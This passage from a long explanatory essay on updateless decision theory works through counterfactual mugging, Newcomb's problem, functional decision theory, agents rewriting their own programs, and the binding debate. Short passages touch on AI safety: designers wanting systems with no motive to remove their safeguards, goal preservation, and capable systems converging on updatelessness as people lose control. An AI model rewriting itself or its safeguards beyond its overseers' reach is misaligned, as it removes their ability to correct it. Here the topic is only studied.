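The copy with input 1 considers returning A and needs to know what the other copy would then do. If it reasons that both run the same code and will therefore give the same answer, A and B are both worth nothing. If it treats the other copy's answer as independent and equally likely to be A or B, each option is worth $10. Either way, it has no reason to prefer A. Any reason it found in their shared code would be an equally good reason for the other copy to return A too.

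UDT1 could solve the problem with a suitable mathematical intuition, but whoever wrote that intuition would have worked out the answer beforehand and built it in. The definition of UDT1 allows the first copy to be certain that the second will return B, and the second to be certain that the first will return A. With those beliefs, the first copy would return A and the second would return B.

The corrected version, UDT1.1, ranks whole mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now takes a mapping $f$ in place of a single input and output, and the score is

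$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

With two inputs and two outputs there are four mappings.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Each copy picks a mapping from this table and then looks up the output for its own input. Two mappings tie for first place, so the copies need the same tie-breaking rule, such as taking the one listed first. If each copy broke the tie by tossing its own coin, they would give different answers only half the time.

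UDT1 can also settle on a bad combination of actions when only one combination is best. Suppose that the two copies, again with different inputs, each press one of two buttons. They get $100 each if they both press the first button, $200 each if they both press the second, and nothing if they press different ones. A copy that expects the other to press the first button does best by pressing it too, and if both expect this, both will be right. Comparing whole mappings shows that they should both press the second. *UDT1.01* describes the agent in its different possible situations as a team of players who all want the same thing. Such a team can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve the result by changing only their own action.

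A problem requires UDT1.1 when the best response to one input depends on the response to another. Psy-Kosh's problem does not require it, because every decider receives the same input and returns the same output. Counterfactual mugging does not require it either, because only the response to "tails" matters.

The 2010 version also allows a simpler statement of the whole theory. Write the agent's situation as a program, Env, that takes a policy as its argument, runs the policy wherever the agent or a predictor would, and returns a utility. The updateless agent follows

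$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi \text{Env}(\pi)$$

In counterfactual mugging, Env calls the same policy in both worlds, after tails to determine whether the agent hands over $100 and after heads to determine whether Omega pays out. The worlds depend on each other because the program uses one function in two places, so no special rule is needed to link them.

This search can be too large to carry out. *UDT1.01* counts the policies for an agent that acts repeatedly and receives an observation between actions. With ten yes-or-no choices and a one-bit observation after each, the agent might have to choose in 1,023 different situations, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies, a number with 308 digits. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy, some possible environment rewards that policy and punishes all others. An agent that has to deal with every possible environment therefore can't safely skip any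 policy.

### Taking one box and still updating

Some agents that are not updateless take into account the correlation between a choice and a prediction. The best-known test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box, A, contains $1,000, and a second box, B, is opaque. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has otherwise left B empty.

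An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about what is in box B. For her, taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes only B. A causal decision theorist reasons that nothing he does now can change the contents of B, so he takes both boxes. Neither has observed anything that bears on what is in B, so we can't tell from this problem whether they update on their observations.

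In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher made both boxes transparent. The predictor now fills B only if she predicts that the agent will leave A behind after seeing that both boxes are full. Suppose an evidential decision theorist sees the $1,000,000 in B. Conditional on that observation, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only B is worth $1,000,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out in advance, so she will usually leave B empty for such an agent.

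The ranking changes when the agent evaluates policies using its prior. Assume the agent takes both boxes whenever it finds B empty. Leaving A behind when both boxes are full is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010, on average. Always taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. An updateless agent therefore takes only B and gives up the $1,000 in A, even though it can see that B is full.

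In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist takes one box if she can't see what is in it and both boxes if she can. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold. An updateless agent doesn't need one, because it can choose a policy that ignores what it sees. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory also updates on observations, although it treats the prediction as depending on the agent's own reasoning. Its followers take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem but refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

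Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure in a more natural setting. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count his death as a loss of $1,000,000. Once he is in the city, he would keep his money under either causal or evidential reasoning. Under the prior, his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 if his policy is to pay, and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if his policy is not to pay.

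An updateful agent considers paying the driver and paying Omega the same mistake, because each is a pure loss given what the agent knows. But the hitchhiker who pays does benefit from his policy, which is probably why he is alive, while the agent that pays Omega after tails never benefits. *UDT1.01* classifies the desert case as one where the policy affects what happened earlier in the agent's own world, and counterfactual mugging as one where it affects a different world. Someone could consistently care about the first effect and not the second, but an agent that ranks policies by the prior does not distinguish between them.

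An updateless agent refuses to pay in a case called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that will cost $10,000. Omega sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending $100. Omega explains all this in the letter. An owner who follows evidential decision theory reasons that if she sends the money, the house must be free of termites, so she pays. An owner with this policy loses $199 on average, because she pays $100 in the 99% of cases without termites and loses $10,000 to termites in the rest. An owner who never pays loses only the $100 that termites cost on average. She has termites whenever she receives a letter, but paying would not have got rid of them.

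### Related theories

Soares and Fallenstein trace UDT to two ideas. One is to select policies instead of actions, which the philosopher David Gauthier advocated in 1994. The other is to treat a decision as the output of an algorithm that may also be running elsewhere. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at this second idea independently.

Selecting policies is not enough to make an agent cooperate with an identical program in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program observes anything before it moves, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. A causal agent that thinks its copy will cooperate with probability $p$ expects $2p$ from cooperating and $2p+1$ from defecting, so it defects whatever $p$ is. An agent that considers what follows from each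 possible output of their shared algorithm compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

Theories related to UDT combine these ideas in different ways. Drescher argues in his book that an action can be a means to a goal without causing it, as when leaving the $1,000 behind is a means to finding box B full. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from 2010, is mainly about the standpoint from which the agent chooses. The agent uses the probabilities it had before seeing any evidence to rank complete strategies, then follows the best one. This requires no theory of algorithms. Joshua Von Korff had also come up with a version of counterfactual mugging before Nesov, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported Von Korff's work in 2007.

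Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, is the closest to UDT. It uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which represent causes as arrows between variables. A causal decision theorist evaluates an action by setting the variable for that action and seeing what changes further along the arrows. A functional decision theorist instead sets a variable for the output of her decision procedure, which has arrows to both her action and anyone's prediction of it.

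The two theories also treat observations differently. When a causal agent observes $y$ instead of $x$, it conditions on $y$. A functional agent changes which variable it sets, from the output of its procedure on $x$ to the output on $y$. The input $X$ plays the same role in Dai's algorithm. The formula Yudkowsky and Soares published selects actions, as UDT1 does, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects policies, like UDT1.1.

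Armstrong developed anthropic decision theory for problems like Psy-Kosh's, in which several agents may be in the same position. An agent that follows it chooses as though it controlled every decision linked to its own, and weights the outcomes by the ordinary probabilities, such as 1/2 for a fair coin. It doesn't consider how likely it is to be one person or another. Armstrong begins with identical agents and extends the method to agents that differ. He claims that following the theory brings certain gains, but doesn't present it as the ideal decision theory.

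### What does one's own output imply?

In all the versions of UDT, the agent has to suppose that its algorithm returns a particular output. But $S$ is a fixed program that can return only one output on a given input. If it returns "refuse", the statement that it returns "pay" is mathematically false, like a wrong answer to a sum. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can't just add the false statement to what it knows and deduce the consequences. It needs some way to conclude that Omega would have predicted "pay" and the coin would still have been fair. Dai's mathematical intuition is a placeholder for this ability, and McAllister's definition requires only that its probabilities for each option add up to one.

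The agent might try conditioning on its own output like any other fact. Soares and Fallenstein describe two problems with this. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't choose some option, that option has a probability of zero, and conditioning on it is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain, conditioning can still mislead it. For example, an agent might be almost sure to take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays damaged its hardware. Conditional on taking the better action, it is probably damaged, so the better action looks disastrous. Dai hoped that conditioning could still work if the agent conditioned on a logical statement of the form "this source code outputs this policy", using probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about mathematics. That would require a theory of how to assign such probabilities, which Dai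 listed as an open problem in 2009.

The supposition is easy to carry out in functional decision theory once someone supplies the graph. Researchers can test a causal arrow by changing one variable and observing another. Nobody has an equally good method for finding out which facts depend on an algorithm's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They are optimistic that the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

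The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under an impossible supposition, and he doubts that the agent needs to make one. He suggests that it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses to pay. Such agents are possible, so this involves no contradiction, but the agent must still decide what else would be different if it were that kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision procedure. They concluded that it would also have to imagine the predictor responding to the new procedure, which brings back the original question.

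Restating the theory as a search over programs also leaves the question open. The search is simple because whoever wrote Env has already decided where Env runs the agent's policy. If Omega makes its predictions by running a copy of the agent, Env uses the policy in both worlds, and the best policy is to pay. If Omega only looks up how people from the agent's home town usually behave, Env uses the policy once, and the best policy is to refuse, even if Omega is just as accurate. The agent would therefore have to know which program describes its world. That includes knowing whether unfamiliar code always gives the same output as its own, which no general method can determine for every pair of programs.

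Dai left other parts of the algorithm open too. An agent that cares about physical things, such as people or money, needs a way to translate its preferences into preferences about how programs run. It also needs a list of programs to care about, which Dai suggested might have to include every mathematical structure. *UDT1.01* adds that the prior must contain, from the beginning, everything an ordinary agent would learn along the way about who can predict it and how well. If an unknown mathematical fact replaces the coin in Nesov's story, the agent must also decide how much mathematics to put in the prior. For uncertainty about mathematics, Dai adopted the rule of maximising expected utility but described it in the post as "a temporary placeholder".

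## Why would an agent that can rewrite itself stop conditioning?

Once an updateful agent learns that Omega's coin has landed tails, it has no reason to adopt Dai's procedure, because it judges paying to be a pure loss. The day before the toss, heads and tails are still equally likely, so it would prefer to be an agent that pays, and it can become one if it can edit its own program.

*Updateless decision theory*, a LessWrong reference page, calls both causal and evidential decision theory *dynamically inconsistent* on this problem. Their followers would see the value of agreeing if Omega asked beforehand, but they refuse when the time comes. An agent has *reflective stability* if, by its own standards, it does not want to replace its way of deciding. An updateful agent that expects to meet Omega lacks reflective stability.

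### The argument

An agent's *successor* is the program it will run from tomorrow. If the agent does not change its program, its successor will be updateful, as the agent is now.

1. Before an observation, the agent ranks possible successors by how well it expects things to go if it runs each of them. It uses its present probabilities and its present utilities.
2. The successor at the top of this ranking carries out the policy with the highest expected utility by those probabilities.
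3. In some problems, an updateful successor would carry out a different policy, which has a lower expected utility.
4. So if the agent thinks such problems likely enough, and can rewrite itself cheaply enough, it will install a successor that doesn't condition when it chooses.

The agent doesn't need any prior sympathy for updateless choice. It is making an ordinary updateful decision in which the options happen to be programs. If successor $s$ follows policy $\pi_s$ and costs $c_s$ to install, the agent picks the $s$ that maximises

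$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(\pi_s,w)-c_s$$

An updateless agent ranks policies by this formula, without the cost. The weights $P(w)$ are the probabilities the agent has when it rewrites itself.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a chance $q$ that Omega will approach it. Paying is worth $4,950 on average in Nesov's game, so rewriting gains 4,950$q$ dollars before costs. If $q$ is one in a million, that is about half a cent. An agent would hardly bother to rewrite itself for one game, but a single rewrite can cover many games. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny, 2023) calls this a "meta-commitment". The agent can't list all the problems it will face, so it resolves to act in each one as it would have wanted to commit to acting if it had known about the problem when it made the resolution.

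The agent planning ahead would prefer a successor that gives the ruled-out worlds their full original weight, not just part of it. Suppose Omega's prize is only $101. Under the prior, paying is still worth 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100, or 50 cents. A successor that gives the ruled-out world half its original weight values paying at 0.25 × 101 − 0.5 × 100, a loss of $24.75, so it refuses.

### What the steps assume

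The agent must be able to look ahead and must rewrite itself while it is still uncertain about the coin, though it doesn't need to have thought of Omega in particular. An agent that first considers rewriting itself after hearing "tails" ranks its possible successors by probabilities that already exclude heads, so it expects a successor that pays to end up $100 worse off than one that refuses.

The agent must also judge its successors by the values it has now. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider the worry that a highly intelligent system would change its goals to something easier to achieve. They cite Omohundro's 2008 argument that preserving one's goals is a fundamental drive. An agent that scores successors by its present utilities has no reason to create one with easier goals, since such a successor would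 do badly by those utilities.

The same reasoning applies to conditioning if the weights on worlds express concern as well as belief. Before the toss, the agent cares what happens after heads. It can foresee that an updateful successor will stop caring about that once it hears "tails", and to the agent now this looks much like a change of goals. An agent that sees its weights purely as beliefs would describe this differently, but it would install the same successor because it ranks the options the same way.

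The argument requires the predictor to respond to the rewrite. If Omega makes its prediction from an old copy of the program and never learns of the rewrite, a successor that pays will lose $100 after tails and gain nothing after heads, so rewriting costs $50 on average. Step 2 also assumes that the predictor responds to what the successor would *do*. A being that fined every agent that had stopped conditioning, whatever its policy, could make it better to keep conditioning.

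A discussion under *In defense of open minded UDT* identifies a less obvious assumption. Planning and rewriting are equivalent only if a later action has the same correlations with the rest of the world as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. One participant saw the two as different ways of arriving at the same policy. Another thought this was a big assumption and would not want to rely on it in practice. It fails, for instance, if a predictor can easily spot a rewritten program but is bad at guessing what an unmodified agent will decide. Rewriting then earns a reward that the decision alone would not.

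Finally, LessWrong describes self-modification as inherently risky, and an agent that makes a mistake in its own code may be unable to correct it. For a single game that the agent can foresee, signing an enforceable contract would be safer.

### Son of CDT

"Son of X" is the agent that a follower of decision theory X would turn itself into. Son of CDT is the successor that a causal decision theorist would choose. A causal agent values a rewrite only for what the rewrite can cause, so Son of CDT is different from the agent Dai described.

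Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself on Monday and will face Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. If a 99% accurate predictor will study the agent on Tuesday, the rewrite can affect her prediction. A successor that takes only the opaque box is then worth $990,000, and one that takes both is worth $11,000, so the agent installs the one that takes only the opaque box. Now suppose she made her prediction on Sunday. If $x$ is the probability that the million is already in the box, a successor that takes one box is worth 1,000,000$x$ dollars. One that takes both is worth $1,000 more, so the agent prefers it. Since the agent can install only one program, it installs one that checks when the prediction was made, then takes both boxes if that was before the rewrite and only the opaque box if it was after.

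Stastny makes the same distinction in counterfactual mugging. If Omega made its prediction before the agent became updateless, Son of CDT refuses to pay, because the rewrite can't have caused the prediction. Son of EDT, the successor of an evidential decision theorist, can still pay, because the decision to rewrite was evidence of what Omega had already predicted. The table assumes both agents rewrite themselves on Monday. Its last column is for an agent that follows UDT with a prior from before all its evidence.

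| Problem on Wednesday | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, prediction made on Tuesday | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, prediction made on Sunday | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Mugging, prediction made on Tuesday, coin unknown on Monday | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging, prediction made on Sunday, coin unknown on Monday | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging, agent already knew on Monday that the coin was tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

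The difference can appear even without a predictor. Suppose two identical causal agents in separate buildings will play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, and each considers rewriting itself before the game. Neither agent's rewrite affects anything in the other building, so each treats the other's move as fixed and installs a successor that defects. The successors get 1 each, but would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. If each could read the other's new program before moving, a rewrite could affect the other's move, and both agents might do better by rewriting themselves to cooperate with programs like their own.

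Son of CDT would not rewrite itself again, because it still ranks policies from Monday's standpoint and so still prefers the policy that was best on Monday. It is as reflectively stable as a UDT agent, but the two disagree in three of the five rows. Reflective stability therefore gives an updateful agent a reason to stop conditioning but doesn't determine which updateless agent it should become. That depends on the theory it starts with and when it rewrites itself. A causal agent should do so early, because it can't influence predictions made before the rewrite, though it will then commit with less knowledge.

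Some people find this an unattractive way to arrive at a decision theory. What Son of CDT does depends on what a causal agent believed on a particular Monday, and a rule that treats Sunday's predictions differently from Tuesday's looks like a historical accident. Someone who trusts causal decision theory can reply that choosing a successor is just another decision, and that there is no special reason to distrust the theory there. The different treatment is a problem only for someone who already thinks the date of a prediction shouldn't matter.

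### Facts the agent has always known

Benja Fallenstein once based a position on the limit. In an April 2010 post, *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*, Fallenstein argued that an agent should pay Omega, and that the only reason to pay is that the agent would have wanted to turn itself into one that pays.

This matters for events that predate the agent. Suppose the toss happened before anyone was born, and the opposite result would have led Omega to make the sky green. Everyone who has ever lived has seen a blue sky. Nobody could ever have rewritten themselves while the colour was still open, so on the view Fallenstein held at the time, nobody had a reason to pay. An agent that is updateless about events before its own existence would pay anyway, because it ranks policies by a prior in which the sky might have been green, even though it never actually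 held that prior.

Fallenstein later decided in favor of paying in the blue-sky case too. If the sky had turned green, the people who now see a blue one might never have existed, but Omega could still have predicted what they would decide and acted on the prediction. The reasoning "I exist, so the sky is blue, so I should refuse" would then have affected the real world, although nobody was there to think it. A person who reasons this way under a blue sky can't make the same reasoning reach a different conclusion in Omega's calculation.

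Fallenstein's other reason was a kind of problem in which an agent's choice bears on whether it will ever face that choice. In a milder version of the example, Omega wakes a woman in the year 2100, long after an even chance determined whether humanity flourished or died out. Omega gives her a button only if humanity flourished and Omega predicted she would press it, or if humanity died out and Omega predicted she wouldn't. Its predictions are right 99% of the time. Pressing the button does nothing except lower her utility by 1 unit, and she values humanity's survival at 1,000 units.

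When she conditions on having the button and on her choice, she thinks it 99% likely that humanity flourished if she presses. She values pressing at 990 − 1 = 989 and not pressing at 10, so she presses. Under the prior, humanity flourishes half the time whatever her policy is, and she gets the button half the time. A policy of pressing is therefore worth 500 − 0.5 = 499.5, and a policy of not pressing is worth 500.

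The updateless answer is clearly better in this example, but a causal agent that conditions also reaches it. Once that agent has the button, it takes humanity's fate as given, so it sees no point in giving up 1 unit. The example is an argument against combining updating with evidential reasoning, which also went wrong with Christiano's calculators, but not against Son of CDT.

### Wanting to be bound

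Rewriting oneself is a form of what philosophers call *binding*, irrevocably fixing one's own future actions. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) used the idea to defend standard decision theory against puzzles about infinity. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Taking a single piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, whatever she does with the others. So whichever piece she is offered, she does better to take it, and she ends up expelled.

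Eve would avoid this if she could bind herself to stop after, say, a thousand pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that binding can be extremely useful, but they don't consider Eve irrational for being unable to do it. Rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

An updateful agent can say the same about Omega. It regrets that it had no chance to bind itself, but it sees no mistake in refusing to pay now. Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. But if someone commits in this strict sense, their later self only carries out the plan and no longer decides anything on the basis of its information and goals. If that is right, the case for binding applies only to Monday's decision, and Wednesday's payment is not a rational choice.

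Wanting to be bound does not always count in favor of the bound state. If a rich eccentric will pay a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believes that whales are fish, it may be rational to take a pill that produces the belief. The belief is still false, and someone who already holds the evidence about whales has no better reason to accept it than before. Defenders of updateless choice can answer that the eccentric rewards a belief, whatever the person does with it, while Omega rewards a policy of paying. That difference is real, but it doesn't quite meet the objection, which needs only one case where good reasons for becoming a certain way are not good reasons for what one then thinks or does.

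However, the defence by appeal to binding has its own problem. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines the claim that disastrous results don't count against a decision rule if they arise only when agents can't bind themselves. He shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. For example, if the claim were true, critics of causal decision theory couldn't hold a causal agent's losses in Newcomb's problem against the theory, because the agent does badly there only if it can't bind itself before the prediction. Critics who do count those losses against the theory can't also excuse the updateful agent's losses to Omega on the ground that it couldn't bind itself.

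Demski's *Understanding Trust* approaches the question from AI safety. Designers of a highly capable system need it to have good properties at the start and no motive to modify or remove its safeguards later. Demski studies which properties of an agent persist over time, or "tile", and sketches results for several versions of UDT. Whether paying Omega counts as rational hardly matters for this purpose, because if an updateful agent will soon turn itself into something else, its designer should be studying what it will become.

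*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping the recommendations but dropping the claim that they come from a theory of rational choice. It attributes them instead to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. An agent could then agree with Schwarz about what maximises expected utility now, and still pay because it wants to cooperate with the past self that would have made the plan. This requires less than a new decision theory, but it gives only agents that care about such cooperation a reason to follow the recommendations.

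How much an agent gives up by going along with its earlier plan varies. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates "all-upside" cases, where the gains go to the agent that is deciding, from "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, where they go to other possible selves that it no longer believes in. An agent choosing its successor on Monday has no reason to distinguish them, since both raise its expected utility, but by Wednesday the difference is considerable. A decision theory can get the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones, so an agent that objects only to paying Omega need not return to full conditioning.

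### Motives that don't depend on rewriting

Stastny asks what could move someone who wasn't born an updateless agent to act like one, and finds three routes besides the meta-commitment.

Such a person might care about the worlds the evidence has ruled out, perhaps because she thinks they exist somewhere. This gives her a reason to pay Omega even if she first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so long as she finds it credible enough that in another world she was born into the other branch. Caring about those worlds gives an orthodox causal agent no reason to pay, because it can't affect them. This reason is also harder to defend when Omega bets on a digit of π instead of a coin. Once she knows the digit is even, a world in which it is odd is impossible, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to have preferences about impossible worlds.

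She might instead suspect that she is a simulation. If Omega makes its prediction after heads by simulating someone who has just heard "tails", then the experience of hearing "tails" occurs once if the coin lands heads and once if it lands tails, so she puts the chance that she is the simulation at one half. Provided she cares about the real person's money, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, the same as under the prior. Even a causal agent would then pay, because a simulated decision to pay causes the reward.

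But this reasoning fails easily. It is hard to reconcile with Nesov's condition that Omega never lies, since a simulated person who is told that the coin landed tails is told something false. Omega may need only a rough simulation that gives different answers from the real agent. It could also simulate an agent that reasons identically but has other goals. A simulated agent that values staplers has no reason to give up anything for a real agent that values paperclips. And agents that form beliefs about which copy they are can accept Dutch books, as Beauty did.

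The remaining way to reach UDT is to reject the alternatives. One can reject causal decision theory for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, perhaps evidential decision theory for paying in XOR blackmail, and updateful theories in general for depending on this sort of reasoning about copies. Stastny thinks the last objection gives the case for UDT most of its force. But someone who reaches UDT by elimination still has to choose its prior and decide which facts to set aside, and rejecting the other theories doesn't help with either choice.

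These motives lead to different kinds of agent. Someone who pays Omega out of concern for other worlds will also pay when the coin landed before she was born, while Son of CDT won't. Stastny regards the meta-commitment as relatively unproblematic, but it can't justify being updateless about anything the agent knew from the start. Concern for other worlds can justify being updateless about empirical facts the agent has always known, such as facts about the sky, but not about mathematical facts, such as facts about π.

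### Would real systems end up updateless?

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of rational agents, thinks some agents that can rewrite themselves might become updateless. He uses "updateless" for any agent that doesn't condition on its observations and forget the other worlds, whether or not it follows Dai's proposal. He doesn't expect machine-learning systems to be like this, or at least probably not by the time people lose all control of them. But he says systems that can see how they work and easily modify themselves might quickly converge on reflective stability, and therefore on updatelessness.

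He adds that they might not. He claims more firmly that the arguments that lead people to expect such systems to develop a utility function are equally good arguments that they would become updateless, and perhaps end up without a utility function.

A system could fail to converge on updatelessness because the first step of the argument assumes an agent with a single set of probabilities by which to rank its successors. Training may instead produce a collection of habits and rules of thumb that work well in different situations. Such a system might keep a few commitments, as people do when they retaliate against a cheat even though it no longer benefits them, and go on conditioning everywhere else.

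## Is it rational to follow the plan once the coin has landed?

Suppose the agent never rewrote itself, signed no contract, and first heard of Omega after the coin had landed tails. Omega now asks for $100. Whatever kind of agent it might once have wished to become, it can now choose only whether to pay. Even Nesov granted in *Counterfactual Mugging* that paying seems absurd at this point, because nothing good comes of it.

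### The case for keeping the money

The simplest argument for refusing to pay relies on the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each action would bring, it should take the action with the highest utility. After tails, the agent is certain that it will be $100 poorer if it pays and no poorer if it refuses, so by this principle it should refuse.

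MacAskill, a philosopher, supports the principle with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she simulated the agent and predicted it would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have left that box empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the only person left in the universe and will never face a predicted choice again. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left.

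That recommendation comes from comparing policies before the boxes are open. An agent that would take Left even on seeing a bomb will see one only if the predictor makes a mistake, which happens with probability $10^{-24}$. An agent that would take Right almost always pays $100. The first policy is therefore better unless burning to death is worse for the agent than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. As in Nesov's game, all the benefit of the better policy is in worlds the agent has ruled out. The differences are that the sacrifice in Bomb is much larger and the agent is much less likely to face it.

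People who favour paying Omega often point out that agents with a policy of refusing do worse. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that decision theorists have long accepted that it can be better to be irrational. Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. She is very good at predicting people, so she would probably have left him alone if he were the kind of man who refuses. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane not to pay. He might wish he had never received the threat, but he can't choose that now. An updateful agent can say the same about Omega's $10,000. Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

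MacAskill argues more generally that we can use expected utility to judge acts, characters and rules separately, and that the best character will sometimes produce an act that isn't the best one available. For example, defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but someone who will face many such dilemmas among people who can tell what she is like should be the sort of person who cooperates. MacAskill calls this approach global, and thinks that a global causal decision theory can capture what is attractive about functional decision theory. In Nesov's game, however, global causal decision theory doesn't recommend even the disposition to pay, because an agent that has already heard "tails" expects only a loss from having it.

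In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden defends a theory that seems to explain why an earlier point of view should have no authority. He argues that what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what she believed at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes have no special status compared with her beliefs about other people's. Suppose a woman steps into a teletransporter in New York, and one exact duplicate of her appears in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. To work out what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe, we need to know her evidence, but we don't need to decide whether she is the same person as the woman who left New York.

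In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2013) takes the same approach to action. In one example, a Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist and knows that he will be a fervent rightist by 60. He can bind himself now to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will want to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he makes both gifts, they cancel out, and at both ages he would have preferred to make neither. Hedden does not think this makes him irrational, because a person's options are the decisions he can make at the time, and the nobleman could never decide on both gifts at once. His younger and older selves are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma who both defect and so do worse than if both had cooperated.

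This counts against paying Omega out of obedience to an earlier self, but an updateless agent pays for a different reason. It had no plan before the toss. It pays because it now ranks policies by a prior, and its way of ranking them is part of its present state. Hedden also rejects conditioning as a rule connecting yesterday's beliefs with today's, and replaces it with a rule about what to believe given one's present evidence. An updateless agent can follow that rule and be sure that the coin landed tails. It also doesn't need to choose a whole policy at once, since only its response to tails matters here and paying is a decision it can make now. Hedden's view leaves open whether an agent should now care about worlds it knows are not actual.

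### What does the average prove?

Both sides agree that by the prior, paying is better than refusing by $4,950. They disagree about whether this matters after tails.

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski took the claim that UDT gets the most utility to mean that it gets the highest expected utility by its own prior. MacAskill found this standard implausible. Suppose someone's prior was that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. By this standard, it seems she should still order avocado. Demski answered that she shouldn't, because "order whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and it has higher expected utility by her prior than "always order avocado". Planning and conditioning agree in this example, as they do in the case of the commuter's umbrella, so it can't help us decide about cases where they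 disagree.

Demski compared an agent in Bomb that complains about its policy after seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with trillion trillion to one odds in his favor, lost, and now complains that the bet was unreasonable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a bad result proves a policy was bad. But a gambler who has lost can't undo the bet, while the agent can still take the other box, so a closer comparison would be a gambler who can leave without paying.

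Another reply to MacAskill describes such a bet. A good predictor offers to bet $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin, and nobody will enforce the result, so the agent can back out if it loses. If it wins, the predictor will pay only if she predicted that the agent would have paid after losing. A policy of paying after a loss has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out whenever it loses, so it collects nothing when it wins. The structure is the same as in counterfactual mugging, but paying seems much more natural here. That may be because this agent accepted a bet, so paying settles a debt, whereas Nesov's agent never agreed to anything.

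Demski also thinks that a decision problem should come with some way of saying how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents on how they handle the whole arrangement. MacAskill's description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so Demski counts the worlds without a bomb as part of the problem. For MacAskill, the problem begins when the agent sees the boxes. Someone who opposes paying can accept all of Demski's calculations and even agree that an engineer should build agents that pay. They would still not be updateless, because they deny that a policy's value over the whole arrangement determines what an agent should do at one point in it.

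### A mugging in which payers always gain

Two writers on LessWrong independently proposed a symmetric version of Nesov's game in which payers don't need to appeal to an average to justify paying. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
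|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

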